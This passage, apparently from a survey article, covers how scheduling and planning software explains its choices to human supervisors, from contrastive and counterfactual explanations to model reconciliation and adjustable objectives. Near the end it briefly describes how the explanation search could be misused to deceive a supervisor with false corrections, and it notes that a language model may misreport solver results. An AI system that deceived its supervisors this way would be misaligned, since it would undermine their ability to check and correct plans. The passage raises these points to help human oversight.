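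In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot named Tom sets up a shelf 8 minutes into the plan, long before another robot, Jerry, arrives with the pallet for it. A user asks why Tom doesn't wait at least 8 more minutes. The software adds that constraint, and the new plan finishes 7.5 minutes later because Tom is still in the way when Jerry needs to reach the shelf. The user can then ask another question about either plan.

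### Solving the rest of the plan again

Skipping the third step and swapping only the two assignments in question can exaggerate the delay the supervisor's request would cause. Suppose a third drone, C, is standing by. It is too far from site 1 to be useful there, but it could reach site 2 in 8 minutes. The scheduler's plan is still the best, at 11 minutes. If the software only swaps A and B, the expected plan appears to add 7 minutes. If it solves the problem again, it sends A to site 1 and C to site 2, which takes 12 minutes, so the request adds only 1 minute.

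Keeping the rest of the plan fixed can make the supervisor's idea look worse than it is, but never better. A supervisor who discovers this has good reason to distrust later explanations.

Krarup and colleagues measured how much time solving again takes by generating 840 random questions about 12 planning problems, such as scheduling a space station's crew or a building's lifts. For every problem, the median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds. Extra constraints sometimes made planning faster, because they left the planner fewer options to search. But the planner failed to answer 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was 3 minutes for most problems. It did worst on the 120 questions that forbade an action already in the plan, failing on 30 of them.

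Those 4 seconds cover only the search for a first workable plan, which may be a poor one. If the software spends longer improving the original plan than the alternative, the comparison will exaggerate how much the supervisor's request worsens the plan. A fair comparison gives both searches the same time, as Krarup and colleagues did when they compared the quality of the plans. The supervisor could then wait as long for the answer as for the original plan. A company planning next week's rosters can wait that long, but a drone supervisor who gets a new plan every few minutes probably can't.

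On the harder problems, many of the constraints from the random questions also led the planner to a better plan than the original, and in the most extreme case the new plan was about a third shorter. When this happens, $\Delta$ is negative, and the software should offer the new plan instead of justifying the old one. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) similarly argue in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* that planning should take the expert's knowledge into account, because planners can't be expected to find the best plan once times and quantities are involved.

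A planner may also satisfy the constraint without doing what the supervisor meant. If drones can visit more than one site, the planner could send drone A to site 2 and then to site 1. Krarup and colleagues point out that their method does not stop the planner from carrying out the requested action and then immediately undoing it.

### Showing who gains and who loses

In a large schedule, two plans with nearly the same score may differ in dozens of assignments, and a list of them all would explain very little. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, deal with this by penalising changes. When their software solves the problem again, it maximises

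$$\alpha \times \text{quality} - \beta \times \text{number of changes}.$$

A large $\beta$ gives a short list of differences, but the new plan may be slightly worse than the best one, so the request again seems to worsen the plan more than it does. A large $\alpha$ gives a more accurate estimate of this effect but a longer list. In their tests, producing an explanation was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than solving the original problem, but the two times usually differed by less than a factor of ten.

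The researchers showed 207 computer science students solutions that were deliberately bad for them personally, such as an unwelcome set of tasks. Each student saw two or three of these solutions, each followed by a different one of three replies. The first just said, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The second gave the total loss if the student got their way, and the third listed what each person would gain or lose. Students rated their satisfaction with the solution and their desire to complain from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the two problems closest to scheduling:

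| | Tasks: satisfaction | Tasks: desire to complain | Vehicle routes: satisfaction | Vehicle routes: desire to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 1.79 | 3.82 | 2.14 | 3.89 |
| "Sorry" | 1.63 | 4.00 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| Total loss | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Each person's gains and losses | 2.59 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.85 |

The apology did little, but both contrastive explanations helped. Average satisfaction still stayed below the midpoint of the scale, which is reasonable because the students still had a solution that was bad for them. All the solutions were optimal, so we can't tell from the experiment whether such explanations would help a supervisor notice a bad plan or just make them complain less about it.

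### Testing single moves and swaps

Sometimes a supervisor only wants to know whether one small change would help. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) presents a fast way to answer this for schedules that aim to finish all the work as early as possible. The method uses a graph with a node for every possible assignment, such as "nurse 1 does task 3". Arrows called attacks join assignments that can't both hold, such as giving one task to two nurses. A schedule is a selection of these nodes. It is workable if the selected nodes don't attack each other and between them attack every node left out, which means each task has exactly one nurse.

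The method then tests two kinds of change. Suppose the busiest nurse finishes after $C_1$ hours and another nurse after $C_2$. Moving a task of length $p$ from the first to the second can help only if

$$C_1 - C_2 > p,$$

and swapping it for a shorter task of length $q$ can help only if

$$C_1 - C_2 > p - q.$$

When a schedule fails one of these tests, the software adds or removes an arrow so that the selection no longer works. That arrow identifies the task to move or swap, and the software can turn it into a sentence. For example, if one nurse has tasks of 5 and 3 hours and another has a single 4-hour task, they finish after 8 and 4 hours. The 4-hour gap is longer than the 3-hour task, so moving that task to the second nurse means all the work is done after 7 hours instead of 8.

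A schedule can pass both tests without being the best. Suppose one nurse has tasks of 6 and 5 hours and another has tasks of 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. The work takes 11 hours, and moving one task or swapping two can't shorten it. If one nurse took the 6-hour task and two of the 2-hour tasks, both would finish after 10 hours. Čyras and colleagues accept this limitation because proving that a schedule is the best possible can take far too long. A supervisor can use their graph to confirm that a proposed change is an improvement, but not to rule out a better plan that needs several changes at once.

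Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, extended the method to cover travel, skills and equipment. They tested it on 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utility companies. The employees had to repair schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule. In one question, operator 1 had one job and operator 2 had three, and a correct answer was to give one of operator 2's jobs to operator 1. This shortens the longest round trip from about 22 units to 19.5, measured in straight lines on the map.

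Each participant answered half the questions by hand and half with a tool that suggested changes and showed their effects. They got 74 per cent right with the tool and 54 per cent by hand, and the median time per question was 71 seconds with the tool and 368 seconds by hand.

The difference in speed is convincing, but the difference in accuracy is less so, because the tool's own checks decided which schedules counted as correct. Participants who followed its suggestions until there were none left were therefore likely to pass. The tool sometimes missed better solutions that people found by hand. In a question about equipment, its suggestions led users in a loop, and only 29 per cent of all respondents got the schedule right. The statistical test on accuracy also treated 608 answers from 28 people as independent. Because nobody used the tool without its explanations, some or all of the benefit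 may have come from the software doing the arithmetic, not from the explanations.

### Explaining a schedule through other people's preferences

When people compete for shifts or desks, someone who misses out may care less about the total score than about who got the place and why. Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, built a system called EXPRES for such cases. They tested it on the allocation of office desks at the bank J.P. Morgan, which ranked its employees' preferences in this order:

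1. A minimum number of days in the office.
2. A desk on the day of an important meeting.
3. A desk on the same day as a colleague from the working group.
4. A desk on a favourite weekday.

Suppose Edith wants to come in on Thursdays but doesn't get a desk. For each person who did, EXPRES finds a preference that the schedule satisfied and that ranks at least as high as Edith's, choosing the highest-ranked one if there are several. Edith learns that three of the five desks went to people who needed their minimum number of days, one to someone with a meeting and one to someone joining a working group. With 50 employees, EXPRES took less than half a second on average to find an explanation.

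Ten managers and assistants tried to write explanations for the same cases. They took about three minutes each, and none gave a full set of reasons. The researchers then showed 28 other employees six explanations for each of two cases, three from EXPRES and three from the managers and assistants, and asked them to choose the three most satisfying for each case. They chose the EXPRES explanations 106 times and the human ones 62 times. In both cases, the favourite was the explanation with the highest-ranked reasons. But at least half of the employees also chose the vaguest human explanation, which for Edith was just that too many people had asked for Thursday.

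EXPRES assumes that the schedule is optimal and doesn't solve the problem again. Its reasons are true, but they don't show what would happen if Edith came in on Thursday. Perhaps the working group could meet on another day without inconveniencing anyone. The system can also produce many explanations for one decision, about 20 on average with ten employees. Pozanco and colleagues see this as useful, because the company could cite Alice's working group if her meeting were confidential. But an employer could just as easily pick the reason that sounds best, even if it had little to do with the outcome.

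Pozanco and colleagues also describe AITA, a system by Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) that assigns tasks by simulating a negotiation among the people involved. Someone who dislikes the result can propose a different allocation. AITA then displays a tree of the negotiation that would follow, showing how the proposal would lead to a worse allocation than the recommended one.

In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) studied scheduling without a central computer. Each person has a software agent that negotiates meeting times with the other agents. When someone asks why a meeting isn't at noon, their agent collects the penalties for the current time and for noon from the agents concerned. To keep the explanation short, it lists the largest penalties for noon first and stops once they add up to at least the total for the current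 time. For example, it might report that the current time carries 2 penalty points in total, while noon would give one participant 3.

The software holds all the other meetings fixed when it shows that noon is worse, so it may overstate how much worse. It can also find that the person asking is right. The researchers took schedules that no single change could improve and asked about the best alternative times for several meetings at once. In 14 to 22 per cent of these cases, the alternative was better, so the software could not validly defend its schedule.

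They also asked 130 people to compare explanations of a meeting schedule that mentioned the preferences of two, three or four participants. The analysis left out three people who had failed both attention checks. When the choice was between two and three, 64 per cent found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and when it was between two and four, 81 per cent did. The study didn't ask people how much they trusted the scheduler, and their finding the shorter explanations easier doesn't show that they understood them better.

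### What would have to change for the expected plan to win

A counterfactual explanation leaves the supervisor's plan alone and changes the facts. It states how different the inputs would have to be for the expected plan to come out best. Here are the answers for the original two drones, changing one input at a time:

| Input | Current value | The expected plan wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| B's flying time to site 1 | 6 minutes | above 13 minutes |
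| B's flying time to site 2 | 14 minutes | below 7 minutes |
| A's flying time to site 2 | 5 minutes | above 12 minutes |
| Weight of a minute at site 1, relative to site 2 | 1 | above 4.5 |

A's flying time to site 1 is missing from the table because no change to it would be enough. Even if A got there instantly, B would still need 14 minutes to reach site 2.

A supervisor can use a list like this to see what to check before overriding the plan. Someone who has heard about bad weather near site 1 can see that it matters only if it delays B by more than 7 minutes. Finding such thresholds is harder in a large schedule, because the software has to search for inputs that make the expected plan at least as good as every other plan. This search is called inverse optimisation.

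Some counterfactuals are useless in practice. Zehtabi and colleagues left vehicle routing out of an experiment on counterfactuals because the explanations would have told people to change the distances between places on a map. That objection is fair if someone wants advice on getting a better result. It matters less for a supervisor checking the scheduler's data, since a distance on the map may be wrong.

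The experiment compared contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones from a method by Korikov and Beck, using 40 computer science students and graduates. In a problem about whose belongings to put in a shared store, participants who saw contrastive explanations had less desire to complain (3.05 out of 5, against 3.81). In a problem about a wedding seating plan, the desire to complain was almost identical in the two groups, at 2.59 and 2.60. Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations raised satisfaction more, but the seating plan results hardly support this. Average satisfaction in that problem was 3.23 before the explanations, and afterwards it was 3.09 in one group and 3.00 in the other.

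### Comparing with the right alternative

A contrastive explanation can leave out much of what a full explanation includes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up its staff card before going to the kitchen for coffee. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and describes software that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs.) A full explanation of why the robot picked up the card has six parts, including its wish for kitchen coffee, a colleague's absence and its preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

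Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations in scenarios where robots made pancakes or flew search-and-rescue missions. The analysis covered 104 participants, who saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a 5-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the rescue drone, about half a point higher than with full explanations. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the robot had acted correctly than people who read none.

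So the experiment is better evidence against long explanations than for contrastive ones. It also didn't test whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones, because the robots always behaved correctly.

When asked directly which explanation they preferred, participants favoured the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suspects that the software sometimes made the wrong comparison. In one scenario, it explained why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Participants may have been wondering why the robot turned the pancake at all, and the contrastive version didn't mention that the pancake was ready. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

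### Typed questions and language models

Krarup and colleagues had users build their questions from a menu of fixed forms, which keeps the meaning clear but is slow and restrictive. A language model can accept questions in ordinary words. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) does this by connecting GPT-4 to an optimisation solver. An expert first writes the optimisation problem in code, and the language model then turns each question into a change to that code.

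In one of their examples, a user asks why the plan doesn't include at least a steam boiler or a furnace for heat. The system adds a constraint that the number of boilers and furnaces must be at least one, and solves the problem again. It replies that building a boiler would raise the cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. Three different things went into this answer:

| Part of the answer | Where it came from | What could go wrong |
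|---|---|---|
| The constraint "at least one boiler or furnace" | Language model | It may not match the user's question |
| The two costs | Solver | The data may be wrong, or the search may have stopped too early |
| The sentence the user reads | Language model | It may misreport the result or add reasons that the solver never found |

The first error is the hardest for a supervisor to notice, because the solver will give a correct answer to the wrong question. If the model had required a boiler and a furnace, the reply would have looked just as precise. Showing the constraint in plain words next to the answer would let the supervisor check it. Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by using prewritten functions for common kinds of question, so that the language model has less code to write. The system also answers some general questions from the language model alone, so a supervisor needs to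 know whether the solver was used for the answer they are reading.

The last error is easy to miss. The solver's calculation showed that the boiler would cost more overall, but not why. If the language model added that boilers burn more fuel, that claim might be true, but the calculation wouldn't support it.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose solver also supplies the reasons. The system adds the user's request as a constraint, and another requiring the new plan to score at least as well as the original. If the original was the best plan and the request makes it worse, the two can't both hold, and the solver finds a minimal set of constraints that conflict. For the drones, the software would require A to visit site 1 and the total flying time to stay within 11 minutes. B would then have to take site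 2, and that flight alone takes 14 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

The system arranges the conflicting constraints in a graph, with a short description of each, and the language model uses this graph to write the explanation. On problems in project scheduling and university degree planning, these explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those the model wrote without the graph. Without it, a model might wrongly tell a user that their alternative was impossible, or refer to "constraints" without naming them.

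Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so such mistakes are probably less common now. The solver's figures still have the advantage that anyone can check them by running the problem again, but they are only as good as the data. If nobody has told the software about a storm in drone B's way, the plan will be wrong, and the language model will still explain it clearly.

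## Finding the fact the supervisor is missing

Sometimes the supervisor is the one with the wrong information. Suppose the supervisor thinks drone B can reach site 2 in 5 minutes, not knowing about a closed area that makes the flight take 14. The supervisor has the other flying times right, so the two plans compare like this:

| | Expected plan: A to site 1, B to site 2 | Scheduler's plan: B to site 1, A to site 2 |
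|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor believes | 4 + 5 = 9 minutes | 6 + 5 = 11 minutes |
| With the closed area | 4 + 14 = 18 minutes | 6 + 5 = 11 minutes |

If the scheduler only reports that the expected plan takes 18 minutes, a supervisor who has just worked out 9 minutes may think the software has miscalculated. Mentioning the closed area would clear up the disagreement.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) named this kind of explanation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier planning software had mostly justified a plan using its own model of the task, a practice they compared to a soliloquy. They proposed finding where the person's model differs from the software's and correcting the differences that make the plan look wrong.

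### What counts as an explanation

A model here lists the starting situation, the goals, and the possible actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. The scheduler has its own model, $M^S$, and an estimate of the supervisor's, $M^H$. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ the cost of the best plan in that model. The scheduler's plan, $\pi^*$, is the best one in $M^S$, but in the supervisor's model it falls short by

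$$C(\pi^*, M^H) - C^*(M^H),$$

which is 11 − 9 = 2 minutes for the drones. An explanation is a set of corrections that makes this gap smaller, where each correction brings $M^H$ closer to $M^S$. If the gap disappears, the explanation is complete. A minimal complete explanation does this with as few corrections as possible. For the drones, it is the fact about the closed area.

A complete explanation may leave some of the supervisor's errors in place. Suppose the supervisor also wrongly believes that bad weather adds 10 minutes to either drone's flight to site 1. Three of the four flying times are now wrong, and the comparison depends on which of them the scheduler corrects:

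| What the supervisor learns | Expected plan | Scheduler's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 21 |
| The closed area | 28 | 21 |
| B's route to site 1 is clear | 19 | 11 |
| The closed area, and A's route to site 1 is clear | 18 | 21 |
| The closed area, and B's route to site 1 is clear | 28 | 11 |
| Everything | 18 | 11 |

Either of two facts is, on its own, a minimal complete explanation. The second is a poor choice, though, because the supervisor would accept the plan but still believe that B can reach site 2 in 5 minutes, and might send it there tomorrow. Chakraborti and colleagues count all corrections equally but note that a designer could give some more weight.

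The fourth row shows that an explanation can stop being complete when the supervisor learns another fact. A supervisor who has heard about the closed area accepts the plan, but no longer accepts it after learning that A's route is clear. A monotonic explanation stays complete no matter which remaining errors the supervisor later corrects. The shortest one here consists of two facts, that the area is closed and that B's route is clear.

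One simpler method is to list every difference, but this list, though always complete, can be very long. Another is to list only the differences that affect actions in the scheduler's plan. This is quick, but it would never mention the closed area, because the scheduler's plan doesn't send B to site 2.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

The software starts from an estimate of the supervisor's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger groups. After each change, it solves the planning problem again, and it stops when no plan beats the scheduler's. Among groups of the same size, it first tries corrections to actions in the scheduler's plan or in the plan the supervisor would currently expect. To find a monotonic explanation, the software instead starts from its own model, puts the supervisor's errors back in, and looks for the largest set that can safely remain.

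Ten differences give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible models, and checking each one requires finding a best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning puzzles after randomly deleting parts of the model. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, the smallest complete explanations had two or three corrections, and the monotonic ones had three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, complete explanations needed four or five corrections, so they were at most one correction shorter than the full list.

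The search was slow. On the block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) describes a logic-based method that is much faster when the explanation is long or the two models differ a lot.

### Testing the explanations on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the study's scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside relies on an old map. Since the map was made, rubble has blocked some paths and others have opened up.

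In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students had to show that each route would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked just enough changes to show both. Participants tended to agree that explanations needed map corrections, but were less sure that corrections alone were enough. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives.

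In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps with a route on each, and had to decide whether the route was the best or merely workable. A right answer added 50 points, a wrong answer took away 20, and asking for an explanation took away 5. Participants could skip a map without penalty. High scorers earned up to $10 on top of their $10 fee. When participants asked for an explanation, they usually gave the right answer.

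This result is weaker than it sounds because the right answer was always "best" for participants who received a minimal complete explanation or the full list of differences, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done just as well. Better evidence comes from five maps where some participants received only the corrections that affected the route. Those corrections showed that the route would work but not that it was the best, and participants generally recognised this.

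At the end, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But every participant had access to explanations, so the increase might have come from practice, or from seeing that the robot never proposed an unworkable route.

### The order and timing of the facts

When an explanation contains several facts, a listener may revise the expected plan after each one. If a friend tells you that the car is ready and the rain will soon stop, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday, you will have planned a shopping trip for nothing. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) used a similar example to introduce "progressive" explanations, which give facts in an order that is easier to follow. Their software learned the order from explanations people had written. It tended to choose orders that changed the listener's expected plan gradually,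 without swinging back and forth.

They tested this with a maze in a damaged nuclear plant, where participants learned one at a time which passages were dangerous. With the learned order, 26 of 27 participants found the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the facts came in order of distance from the start. The difference between the learned and random orders is small enough to be chance, but participants reported a significantly lower workload with the learned order. However, the researchers discarded 76 of 163 responses because people failed a check question or took more than four minutes, which may have removed those who found their explanation hardest to follow.

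The software can also wait to give a fact until it becomes relevant. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) had people supervise a simulated Mars rover without telling them that its storage was limited or that its camera needed calibrating. Participants judged which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable, while solving puzzles on the side. Two of the actions were random and made no sense. The three "online" groups below used slightly different rules for deciding when a fact was needed:

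| When participants received the facts | Average number of actions questioned |
|---|---|
| At random points during the plan | 8.8 |
| All at the start | 7.3 |
| When needed (three online groups) | 4.9 to 5.3 |

Splitting up the explanation therefore helped only when each fact came at a suitable moment. The lower numbers are better evidence of fewer false alarms than of the greater trust that Zakershahrak and colleagues infer from them, because the analysis included only people who had spotted both random actions. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether well-timed explanations make people overlook real mistakes.

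Drone supervisors often have to approve a plan before it starts, so a fact they learn halfway through the flight is too late for that decision. Timing matters more for a supervisor who watches a plan while it is carried out and can step in.

### Working out what the supervisor believes

All these experiments controlled what participants knew, so the software didn't have to guess where their models were wrong, as a real scheduler would. Suppose the supervisor already knows about the closed area but thinks drone A needs 15 minutes to reach site 2, when it needs 5. They expect 18 minutes from their own plan and 21 from the scheduler's. They will ask the same question, "Why isn't A going to site 1?", but telling them about the closed area won't help.

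Some questions reveal more about what the person believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built software for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, the question implies that the user thinks the robot can see one. A language model checks the question against the robot's own records in four steps:

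1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Can it already do what the user is asking about?
3. Has it located such an object nearby?
4. Is an unmet condition preventing the action?

The software uses the first answer that accounts for the disagreement as its explanation. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, it was right every time about objects the robot had failed to locate. It was right 79 per cent of the time about unmet conditions. Some of the errors occurred because a kitchen cabinet was listed in the robot's records as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92 per cent. The language model was fairly small and dated from 2025, so a newer model might do better without the dictionary.

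The experiments had no outside users, and Besch and colleagues left it to future work to explain why one plan is better than another. Such explanations are harder because a question about why something is impossible usually reveals the mistaken belief, while a question about why one workable plan was chosen over another may fit many different beliefs.

Another approach is to keep several guesses about a person's beliefs and update them during a conversation. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) had a chatbot discuss with people whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. The software gave a probability to each of four possible sets of beliefs. When a person was 70 per cent confident in an argument, the sets that were consistent with it shared 70 per cent of the probability and the others shared 30 per cent. The software also learned how each person's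 ratings tended to overstate or understate their confidence. On data from 184 people, it was generally better than earlier methods at predicting how each person would rank the four sets in the next round. The personal adjustment helped significantly in rounds two to four, but not in round five.

Four sets of beliefs written in advance are manageable, but a supervisor could be wrong about any combination of dozens of facts. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) avoid listing the combinations by training software to predict which information will help, without building an explicit model of the person.

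Language models may also be able to infer beliefs from what a person has and hasn't seen. They can solve false-belief tests, in which someone's belief is outdated because they missed a change. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces part of this ability to a mechanism that detects when a representation no longer matches the current situation. A scheduler with a record of which alerts the supervisor had opened might use the same ability to notice that the one about the closed area was still unopened. It would still be guessing, since a colleague might have told the supervisor. For a single doubtful fact, it may be easier to ask the supervisor how long they think B will take.

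### When the scheduler is the one that is wrong

Suppose the closed area reopened ten minutes ago, and the supervisor knows but the scheduler doesn't. B can now reach site 2 in 5 minutes, so the expected plan is better, taking 9 minutes rather than 11. The search will still produce the same explanation as before, because it treats every difference between the models as the supervisor's mistake. A supervisor who believes the explanation will replace a correct belief with a false one. UPS's trouble with inaccurate maps shows that this danger is realistic.

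Naming the fact gives the supervisor something to check. A supervisor told that "the area east of site 2 is closed" can reply that it has just reopened, whereas "Your plan takes 18 minutes" is hard to dispute. The software then needs a way to accept the correction. In Besch and colleagues' system, a user can tell the robot that the drawer is actually closed, and the robot updates its records. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of explanation in which the user may correct the software's model or suggest actions for its plan. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes corrections in both directions, since neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model.

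A software designer could also misuse the search to deceive the supervisor. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to match the planner's model, and point out that without this rule the planner could choose corrections contradicted by its own model. Falsely telling the supervisor that A's route to site 1 is closed would end the argument as quickly as a true correction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on such deception and on hiding a system's goals.

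### When the supervisor has all the facts

In the original two-drone example, the supervisor could have known all four flying times and still expected A to go to site 1. In that case, the two models would be identical and the method would have nothing to correct.

Chakraborti and colleagues overlook this because their definitions assume that people can find the best plan as well as the software can. Their 2018 study suggests otherwise. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was the best one on their map. The scoring may have made them cautious, but checking a route against all the alternatives is also hard. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, attributes the need for explanations to limits on people's reasoning as well as to differences between models. A supervisor who has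 the facts but has missed a consequence needs to see the two plans compared.

The scheduler may not have found the best plan either. If its own model allows a better one, correcting all the supervisor's errors will not make the scheduler's plan look best. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It deals with systems that combine separate decisions with continuously changing quantities, such as a drone's battery charge, and no general method is guaranteed to find the best plan for these systems. A more modest aim is to find the corrections that make the scheduler's plan look better than the one the supervisor expected. In the drone example, telling the supervisor about the closed area would still be enough.

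### Disagreements that facts can't settle

Suppose the supervisor thinks a minute's delay at site 1 matters five times as much as a minute's delay at site 2, while the scheduler counts them equally. If the supervisor also doesn't know about the closed area, the expected plan scores 5 × 4 + 5 = 25 by the supervisor's weights, and the scheduler's plan scores 5 × 6 + 5 = 35. Learning about the closed area corrects the supervisor's flying times and raises the expected plan's score to 34. The expected plan is still better by the supervisor's weights, but by 1 point instead of 10.

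Because a model includes goals and costs, the software could list the weight as another correction: "A minute at site 1 counts the same as a minute at site 2." This is true of the scheduler and would help the supervisor predict the next plan, but it doesn't show whether the weight is right. In the 2018 study, the person's model means their understanding of the robot's model, including its goals. A plan that is best in the corrected model is therefore best by the scheduler's standards, which the supervisor may reject.

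The same problem arises in the shift-scheduling example from Vasileiou and colleagues, where Thanos learns that Rose's preference for the Tuesday morning shift had a higher priority than his. The priorities depend on seniority. Thanos can accept that this is how the scheduler works and still think long-serving staff shouldn't always get first choice.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets a person question the software's reasons and argue against them. The conversation ends when the person says they understand the decision, even if they still disagree with it.

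## Letting supervisors change the objective and see what happens

When a supervisor and a scheduler disagree about priorities, changing the weights may settle the disagreement if the supervisor can see how the change affects the plan.

### How a change of weight changes a plan

In the two-drone example, the choice changes when $w$, the weight of a minute at site 1 relative to a minute at site 2, passes 4.5. The lower score is better:

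| Weight of a minute at site 1 | Expected plan (A to site 1) | Scheduler's plan (B to site 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 26 | 23 |
| 4.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 34 | 35 |
| 10 | 54 | 65 |

A supervisor who moves a slider from 1 to 3 gets the same plan and may think the slider is broken. Moving it from 4 to 5 makes the two drones swap sites, which may look erratic.

A good display would prevent both misunderstandings by showing the plan, the arrival time at each site and the weight at which the choice changes. For example, it could show that gaining 2 minutes at site 1 is worth losing 9 at site 2 only if a minute at site 1 matters more than 4.5 times as much as a minute at site 2. Many people would find it easier to judge that exchange than to pick a weight. The switching point also shows which disagreements don't affect the plan, so two supervisors who would set the weight at 2 and 4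 could see that they want the same plan because both weights are below 4.5.

Larger schedules have many switching points. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives an example from the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose software assigns orders to couriers. In one city, with 349 orders and 284 couriers, the software produced several plans, including these four. The plan with 144 minutes of delivery delay came from an instruction to minimise that delay before anything else, and the other three came from different weights. The last column follows from the totals:

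| Total delivery delay (minutes) | Total travel to pickups (minutes) | Best of the four if a minute of delivery delay counts, relative to a minute of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 177 | 329 | less than 1 |
| 166 | 340 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 158 | 350 | 1.25 to 2.2 |
| 144 | 381 | more than 2.2 |

With equal weights, the top two plans tied at 506 minutes, but the software returned only the one with 166 minutes of delay. A manager who never changed the weights would not know that the other plan was just as good.

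### Choosing goals in the MIT drone experiment

Clare and colleagues tested what happens when supervisors can change the objective during a mission. Their 30 participants, mostly students, each oversaw four simulated vehicles (two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat) in two 20-minute missions. The vehicles had to find and track ten hidden targets and destroy the hostile ones. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, starting with an order to search as much ground as possible and destroy nothing.

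Each participant used one of three interfaces, with ten people per interface. One interface had a fixed objective, which favoured completing many high-priority tasks and reaching them quickly. The other two let participants choose among five goals: covering ground, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these allowed only one goal at a time, and the other allowed any combination.

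A goal had a weight of 1 if the participant chose it and 0.05 if not, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 if not chosen. Participants could not set weights in between because the researchers wanted to avoid anchoring, which is people's tendency to stay too close to the number they start from.

All three groups compared plans on the same display, which showed the current schedule in grey, the planner's proposal in green and a working copy in blue. For each plan, a grid showed the area the vehicles would search, and bars showed the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. When a participant asked "what if?" by dragging an unassigned task into the working copy, the blue display changed to show the effect.

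Clare expected that changing the objective would save participants some of these queries. If the planner's objective gives most weight to fuel, a supervisor who wants more searching has to force search tasks into the plan one at a time, and the next proposal will favour fuel again. Changing the objective once should improve all later proposals. The display did not show the weight at which a plan would change, so participants still had to find it by trial and error.

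### What participants gained

These are the results, averaged over the two missions:

| | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Targets found | 81.0% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified | 43.4% | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
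| Changes to the objective per mission | none | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who destroyed a target when forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The differences in area covered, targets found, tracking and satisfaction with the planner's schedules were not significant. People who could combine goals were more confident, rated their own performance higher and seemed more aware of what was happening in the mission. They were no busier, and at two points in the mission with changing orders they answered messages faster than people with the fixed objective.

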